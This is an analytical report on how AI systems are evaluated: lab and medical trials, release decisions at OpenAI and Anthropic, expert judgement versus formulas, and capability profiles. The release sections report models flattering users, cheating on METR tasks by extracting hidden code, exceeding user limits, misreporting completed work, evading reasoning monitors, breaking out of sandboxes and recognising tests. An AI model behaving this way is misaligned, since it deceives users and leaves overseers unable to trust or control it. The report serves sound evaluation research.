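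Simulated patients were not much better as a substitute for real participants. When a language model played the patient, it identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' success in a scenario also did not predict real participants' success in the same scenario. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong about what to do, while real participants varied a good deal.

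Patients often do not know which symptoms matter, and doctors learn to ask. A medical chatbot meant to advise the public should also ask about missing symptoms, and an exam question that supplies every symptom does not test whether it can. The same exam might be more informative about a tool for doctors, but even that is uncertain. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

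The trial was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for the poor results in identifying conditions. Its age is a more serious limitation, because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether patients would benefit. The participants also imagined an illness from a written description. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

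### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AI developers rely heavily on written questions to test whether their models could help an amateur do dangerous work in biology. Two studies from February 2026 show how much the answer can depend on the test. Both gave novices access to leading models from about mid-2025.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used eight sets of problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results, though the comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite safeguards,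 which is a reason to check refusal scores against what determined users obtain.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together represented work of concern to biosecurity experts. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

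The groups differed by only one success, and two more in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that models made no difference.

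Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to an AI model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. People with access also got further on average, even when they did not finish. For almost every one of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with access than without it.

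If one novice in ten succeeds at a task unaided, the written study's factor of 4.16 would mean a success rate of 42%, and the laboratory estimate would mean 14%. The comparison is loose because the two factors come from different tasks and different people. But the models were about the same age, so their age is a poor explanation for the difference.

Written questions don't test manual skill, which is probably part of the explanation. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. In addition, experts write the test questions, using technical terms and including the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

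Poor use of the models may also have contributed. In the written study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to them. But heavier users were not significantly more successful on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

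A developer who relied on the written scores would probably overestimate how much these models helped a beginner in the laboratory, and might impose stricter safeguards than necessary. Treating the laboratory result as proof of safety would be more dangerous. Its interval includes more than a doubling of success, it provides little evidence about people with training, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models.

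### Where help from AI carried over

In other trials, people with a model did much better than people without one. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare inflammatory disease, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did.

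The contrast with the Oxford trial suggests when users are likely to benefit from a model's knowledge. Medical students know which findings to report and can recognise a plausible suggestion. They also had more to gain from the model, because few students will have encountered the rare disease, while the control group in Oxford could look up common illnesses on a familiar website. These explanations are guesses, since the two trials differed in both tasks and participants.

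Records of software projects show signs of real gains. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced changes that three AI models estimated would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. The models based their estimates on the finished changes, and nobody repeated the work without AI to check them.

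Gains for the person writing the code can also create work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual programmers were still producing more, but time spent on reviews, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. This fits the faults maintainers found in code that had passed its tests.

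*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes an industrial test in which engineers worked with and without an AI agent on two days. The results were worse than the researchers had expected from their earlier, benchmark-like study, in which a language model had performed the key steps. The agent did not help the engineers complete more tasks, finish faster or produce programs that worked better, and it did worst on the tasks most similar to those in the earlier study. The engineers had little experience with agents, and the quality of the code they wrote with the agent was closer to that of the solutions without AI on the second day than on the first, so some of the shortfall may disappear with practice.

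A buyer who already uses AI needs to know whether a higher-scoring model is worth switching to. Trials that compare people with and without AI cannot show this. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that randomised experiments in companies and studies of Italy's ban on ChatGPT all made that comparison. Other researchers have compared how often projects accept code from different agents, but those figures mix the effect of the model with the effects of the tool and the people using it. A company could separate these effects by giving comparable teams different models for the same kind of work and counting what they finish.

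## Release decisions and incidents in which scores and judgement disagreed

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a new model before anyone has run a trial of its effects. The developer has test scores, reactions from a few early users and the opinions of staff who have tried the model, and these sometimes disagree.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and sometimes fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review, which had four parts:

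- Automated tests on fixed datasets measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

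The automated test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although researchers had already published such tests. Managers had to decide between the positive results and the testers' vague concerns, and they launched the model because its early users had responded well.

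By Sunday 27 April OpenAI realised the update had been a mistake. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test whether or not its answers had improved. Testing the changes one at a time didn't reveal the problem, because each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

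The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks, and OpenAI also called the launch the wrong decision. But the testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it could have at the time. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers flag 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so a flagged update would have a 23% chance of a serious fault. That would justify delaying a launch to investigate, though perhaps not cancelling it. The real rates are unknown, and OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind in about a year, which is too few to estimate them.

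OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B test results looked good.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR could not settle on a score for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon here is the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tested the model on more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

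METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. It counted a model as cheating if it exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

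| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating attempts. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success. A higher success rate on long tasks raises the task length at which the model is estimated to succeed half the time.

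Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a weakness. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for programming work it did not do. Discarding them works only if the model cheats about equally on easy and hard tasks, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The missing data helps explain why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

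METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest was far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. METR added that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different test set-up might have produced different figures.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the lower of two. METR's judgement was thus largely about which numbers to trust. The evidence it used had weaknesses too, because OpenAI supplied the scores for its own model and a trend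 cannot show whether a particular model departs from it. But judging that a model is below a distant threshold takes less precision than measuring its time horizon.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

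### From automated tests to staff surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for how well a model can do AI research, because models that speed up their own development could bring other dangers sooner. The company reports its decisions in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's tests and risks.

These decisions relied less on automated tests as the tests became too easy. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model's scores had roughly reached the point where they could no longer rule out the threshold on their own, so it also asked employees who used the model heavily for their judgement. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

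Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that in September the company judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers. The company also judged the model's effect on the speed of research to be in line with current trends. METR's outside testing was consistent with this assessment.

METR also spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees in informal Slack polls estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and a gain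 for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Here an aggregate score was more useful than staff judgement. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 with other companies' models included. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. METR tentatively estimated, partly from interviews and internal data, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

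The biology section of the newest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also uses expert assessment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise in which specialist teams worked on two demanding scenarios with the model's help. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But expert graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were. The ratings and written criticism separate how much work the model saves from whether the resulting plan is any good, while a count of completed tasks would combine the two.

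### Developers as judges of their own models

Replacing a test with judgement gives the developer more freedom to reach the answer it wants. thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks the decisions are usually good, but wants the company to state what result would have changed them. He also rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for speeding up AI research.

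In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' findings and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's estimate of 1.9 does not settle the dispute over Mythos 5.2, because it includes data from a newer internal model.

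In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that METR, an outside organisation, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers and was completely free to form its own conclusions, many of which match his. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

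The main weakness of this answer is that the public cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk.

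METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is good evidence that the company did not dictate METR's conclusions. It doesn't help readers decide who is right, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had a financial interest in the outcome. A numerical threshold announced in advance would let outsiders see whether the company kept to its rule, but Anthropic had used such thresholds and judged that models had reached them without being able to do a researcher's job.

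### GPT-6.1 Astra and the release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better at complex tasks than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and less likely to leave them unfinished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But in internal tests it was worse at staying within the limits users set, sometimes going beyond its task without asking, and it gave less accurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

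Jain described a trade-off between persistence and restraint. An agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use, but one that gets around every obstacle will also get around the ones put there on purpose. Averaging the two qualities could have hidden the decline in restraint, but OpenAI treated the alignment results as a requirement that task success could not offset.

Systematic tests are better than vibe checks at catching this kind of fault. A tester who chats with an agent may well believe its false report of completed work, whereas a test can compare the report with a record of the agent's actions. OpenAI also ran the same tests on the model's predecessor, and the comparison showed that the new model was worse. OpenAI treated the deception as a reason to block the launch, as it had promised after the GPT-4o episode.

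People still had to set the threshold for release, and outsiders would need both the threshold and the scores to know how far short the model fell. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution that month. Its chief executive had joined calls for slower development, and the company had halted work on its most capable models after an incident on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the incident involved a different model. The tests probably contributed to the decision, but outsiders cannot tell whether they would have stopped the release without these other reasons.

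OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI therefore considered the model fit to release even though it still had a fault related to one that had helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show how much OpenAI had improved on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

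### The releases that nobody writes about

The GPT-4o update became a case history because it went wrong in public. When a company launches an update despite testers' doubts and nothing goes wrong, it has little reason to publish an account. Suppose testers had doubts about 30 updates and three turned out badly. If only those three became public, the testers would appear to have been right every time, although they were right about only one in ten.

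Testers may also have approved faulty updates that automated tests caught before launch, and companies rarely describe those cases either. Without a record of both kinds of error, nobody can calculate how often judgement beats scores. When a company stops a release, the public never uses the model, so nobody finds out how much harm it would have done.

Developers also choose what to include in their own accounts. OpenAI is candid about a bad decision in its report on GPT-4o, but the company is explaining its own failure, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to check which change caused the sycophancy. The case still shows that a model can test well and satisfy early users yet have a fault serious enough to require its withdrawal. Estimating how often this happens would require companies to record their testers' views before every launch and publish them with the outcomes.

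### Evaluation awareness and the value of a good score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also had incidents while testing its models' hacking ability. Earlier scores had not ruled out such outcomes, and rare failures remain possible even after a long run of clean results. Anthropic had not anticipated the incidents in its overall judgement either. In its September card, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents.

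OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and later halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the incident of 20 September. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the policy OpenAI published in November asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, set out in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). The company accepts that this will slow its releases.

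Such evidence is harder to get when a model can tell that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves. A model can recognise a test from an invented company name, an oddly tidy set of files or a temptation that is too convenient. This matters even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. It may have learned to behave well only in situations that look like tests, if those were mainly where its training rewarded good behaviour.

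Evaluation awareness weakens good safety scores as evidence more than bad ones. Suppose half of all models are careful and pass a safety test 95% of the time, while the other half are careless and pass 20% of the time. If careless models recognise the test in 80% of cases and then behave exactly like careful ones, their pass rate rises from 20% to 80% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20%).

| | Careless models never recognise the test | They recognise it 80% of the time |
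|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model which passes is careful | 83% | 54% |
| Chance that a model which fails is careless | 94% | 80% |

Before the test, each chance was 50%. With evaluation awareness, a pass hardly changes that, while a failure is still strong evidence of carelessness.

Bad scores can also mislead, because a model may take more risks when it identifies a scenario as simulated. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated scenarios with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. The model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute said that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, but it still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. In some runs, the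 instructions had expressly ruled out the targets.

Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it has become to interpret a good result. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and a model could solve most of them only by breaking out of it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5.2 and the related model Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did.

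The rate would fall if the model behaved better or if it became better at recognising tests, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell the two apart. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model.

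Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to detect evaluation awareness, but it works only if the model writes its suspicions down. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue more generally in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to situations with other tools, incentives or monitoring. Their paper synthesises earlier research and does not estimate how common this is.

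GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI caught and reported such incidents. METR took this as a sign that the company would also detect something worse. If a future model showed far fewer of these faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to distinguish such a model from a better-behaved one with ordinary tests before release, and says that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

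## How reliable expert judgement is, and ways to combine it with scores

Deep access to a developer's systems is useful only if the people who get it judge well. The psychologist Paul Meehl cast doubt on expert judgement in a 1954 book that compared two ways of making predictions from the same facts. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* calls these the clinical method, in which people think about the facts and perhaps discuss them, and the mechanical method, in which a formula gives the answer. To predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, for instance, a parole board can read his file and form an opinion, or a clerk can add up points for his age and previous convictions.

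### Formulas against experts

Grove and Meehl concluded from 136 studies of many kinds of prediction that formulas (the mechanical method) were almost always at least as accurate as expert judgement (the clinical method). In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) measured the difference in a meta-analysis of research on human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither had a large advantage.

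The result held across different tasks, kinds of expert and levels of experience. Experts did worse relative to the formula when their information included an interview. This is a reason for caution about judging a new AI model from long conversations with it, although the research concerned predictions about people. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is the better choice in practice because it costs little, gives the same answer every time and can be checked by anyone.

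Statisticians often fit the weights in such formulas to past outcomes, but Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that even equal weights beat clinical intuition. In a talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he reported that random weights also did better than judges, provided that each weight had the right sign. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's everyday example of comparing how often a couple has sex with how often they argue. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued. Harford warns that the counting can itself do harm, citing a woman who decided to divorce after seeing her totals.

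A small calculation shows why the sign matters so much. Suppose a university wants to predict students' grades from an exam result and a school report. Both are on the same standard scale, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and the best formula counts the exam twice:

best prediction = 2 × exam + report

If a clerk simply adds the exam and the report, the total has a correlation of 0.98 with the best prediction. If the clerk subtracts the report by mistake, the correlation falls to 0.19. Knowing what to measure and which direction is good takes expertise. The exact weights matter less, at least when the measures tend to agree. If the exam and the report had a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between their sum and the best prediction would be only 0.87. Zhang and Hardt found the same pattern in AI benchmarks, where weights mattered most when tasks ranked models differently.

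### Whether judging a new AI system is like predicting grades

Known outcomes, stable cases and repeated feedback help both formulas and experts. The university can test its formula because it eventually learns every student's grades. Next year's applicants will also be much like this year's, so a formula that worked before should work again. An admissions officer who sees the grades of hundreds of former applicants can learn from mistakes too.

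Some questions about AI meet these conditions. A software company that wants to predict whether its programmers will accept an AI-written patch can collect thousands of patches and learn within days whether each one was accepted. A formula based on test results and the size of the patch might well beat an engineer's guess.

Deciding whether a new model is safe to release is much less like this. A developer releases only a few major models a year, and each may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. Some harms take months to appear, others are too rare to show up in a small sample of models, and a cancelled release has no outcome to observe. Nobody can fit reliable weights to so little data. Evaluators also get little feedback, so experience may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

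It can even be unclear whether a change in a measure is good or bad. Fewer rule violations in testing usually mean a safer model, but METR warned that a sharp fall could also mean the model had learned to avoid detection. So although Meehl's research gives good reason to distrust unaided experts, it does not justify trusting a safety index whose makers have never compared it with later incidents.

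Some decisions also depend on what people value. Dawes gives the example of choosing a bullet for the Denver police. Ballistics experts can estimate how well each bullet stops an attacker and how badly it may injure a bystander, but they have no special authority to decide how much each should count. Similarly, experts can estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful answers and how often it wrongly refuses requests, but how to weigh those errors against each other depends on people's values.

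### How judgement fails, and what structure can fix

Experts often disagree about the same case. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and a second review would have reversed about half of the acceptances. If each committee accepted 25 papers out of 100 at random, they would disagree on about 38. The reviewers did better than that, but a single acceptance is still weak evidence that a paper is good.

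Averaging several ratings reduces this inconsistency, more so if the raters work independently. Suppose each rater's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. For the average of four independent ratings, the standard deviation is 5 points. If a senior colleague speaks first and influences everyone, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 7.9 points. Evaluators should therefore write down their ratings before they discuss them. If they then change their ratings, keeping both versions shows how much the discussion mattered.

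Fixed questions also help. "Did the agent do anything that the user had not authorised?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Did the agent behave well?" If raters write down their reasons, a colleague can find a mistake or notice that two people gave the same rating for opposite reasons. A form with fixed questions can still omit what matters most, as the Hamlet Evaluation System's worksheet did for health clinics, so it needs a space for unexpected observations.

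Scoring experts' forecasts is one way to check for overconfidence. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators before an experiment in which AI agents tried to write research papers. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and a 60% chance that the agents would find something of interest to the researchers who had set the question. No paper earned a weak acceptance or better, but the agents did find something of interest. The squared errors of these forecasts are 0.09 and 0.16, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Two forecasts are too few to show that the group was well calibrated, and most respondents were clearly wrong about another outcome. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents completed all the engineering.

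People can easily misremember what they expected if they don't write down their forecasts, just as the programmers in METR's study misjudged how fast they worked with AI. Conflicts of interest are harder to correct. If four employees all rate their company's model 10 points too high, their average will also be 10 points too high, and adding more employees with the same bias won't reduce the error.

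### Local reports and the decision they serve

Ben Connable, who criticised central scoring in Vietnam and Afghanistan, proposed contextual assessment as an alternative. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) describes it as taking account of local conditions and the needs of both commanders and policymakers. Its main idea is to keep local reports attached to the totals.

A review of Connable's *Embracing the Fog of War* in Strategic Studies Quarterly gives an example of how the same count can have different causes. Roadside bombs may increase in one hamlet because a retreating enemy is making a last effort, and in another because insurgents are moving in. Suppose the monthly count rises from four to eight in each. Headquarters sees an increase from 8 to 16 and might send troops to both. With contextual assessment, headquarters would receive the local officers' explanations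 along with the count and could send the troops to the second hamlet.

An AI developer could ask its teams to explain changes in a safety score. If failures doubled in two areas, one team might report that it had adopted a stricter grading rule, and another that the model had begun deleting users' files. A manager who saw only the total score could not tell which increase was urgent.

Local reports are hard to compare if each officer writes about something different. *Putting It All Together*, a text on military assessment, lists six questions for assessment teams to answer, including what has changed, what caused any progress, whether plans should change and how to include assessments from lower levels. A more serious problem is that nobody in a capital can read thousands of reports a month, so staff have to select some, and they may choose the ones that suit their commander. Selecting some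 of the reports at random would make it harder to skew the selection in this way.

In *An Alternative Approach for Operational Assessment*, written for the American research organisation CNA, Zvijac (2012) bases the choice of measures on the commander's next decision. In his example, the naval campaign against Somali pirates, a commander has to decide where to place ships and what rules they should follow. Zvijac considers counts of attacks and arrests poor guides to those decisions. He would ask whether the area where pirates can operate has shrunk, whether they have switched to less effective tactics, and whether they now need costly support such as mother ships.

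For example, pirates might make ten attacks a month both before and after the navy moves its patrols. But if they used to attack from small boats near the coast and now need a mother ship far out at sea, the patrols have made piracy more expensive. For AI, this method would replace the question "Is the agent safe?" with a question like "Can we give the agent access to customers' email next month?" The tests would cover hidden instructions in messages and leaks of private information, and could mostly leave out graduate-level physics questions.

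Zvijac also wants the people who assess a campaign to work separately from those who plan it, to avoid groupthink. He rejects a fixed end state because opponents adapt and political aims change. He admits that his proposal is conceptual, and worries that a series of short steps could lead a campaign off course or treat symptoms instead of causes. Another problem is that without a fixed goal, a commander can call almost any change progress. An AI developer that followed this approach would still need to state in advance what result would stop a release.

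### Profiles instead of one total

A capability profile gives separate results for different abilities. The ADeLe method, for example, rates how much each test item demands of abilities such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. It then uses a model's answers to estimate, for each ability, the level of demand at which the model would succeed about half the time.

| | Reasoning | Medical knowledge | Total |
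|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Model Y | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Demands of a new task | 3 | 4 | – |

In this invented example, the models have the same total, but Y has a reasonable chance of completing the new task and X will probably fail because it lacks medical knowledge. A hospital would therefore find a profile more useful than a total. However, people have to choose which abilities to include and write the rules for rating the items, and a profile cannot show a weakness in an ability they left out. Measuring a model's abilities also doesn't establish how it is inclined to behave, so Model Y might know a great deal of medicine and still flatter patients who ask for the wrong drug.

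### Two research papers and the people who knew the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI on open-ended research, which is hard to score automatically. Blind peer review seemed a poor alternative, partly because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes, as developers could with model variants on Chatbot Arena.

One study introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An AI agent tried to answer the main question from each of two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written the paper reviewed the agent's answer. The agent could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question. One paper was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was about detecting when new data would make a model for tables of data less accurate.

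For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers still gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, a reject and a strong reject. They criticized the choice of data, the reasoning and the dense writing. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

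The agents also received many AI reviews. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the experts later raised. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Even agents that succeeded 78% of the time would fail twice in a row about one time in 20. The reasons for the rejections are more informative, because the same mistakes occurred in both papers. Many of these mistakes also occurred when the researchers gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software.

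The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. One core team member who helped review the agents' work had co-written one of the original papers. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They published the reviews so that others could check them. The result applies to models from mid-2026 and to two questions in empirical machine learning. The original authors had also spent far longer on their papers than the agents did.

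### Reading the transcripts

A transcript, or log, records what a model wrote and did during a test. Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' logs to find out why the papers were poor. The logs showed how the agents used their time and money, which the final papers alone could not have shown. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, although both could check their budgets at any time.

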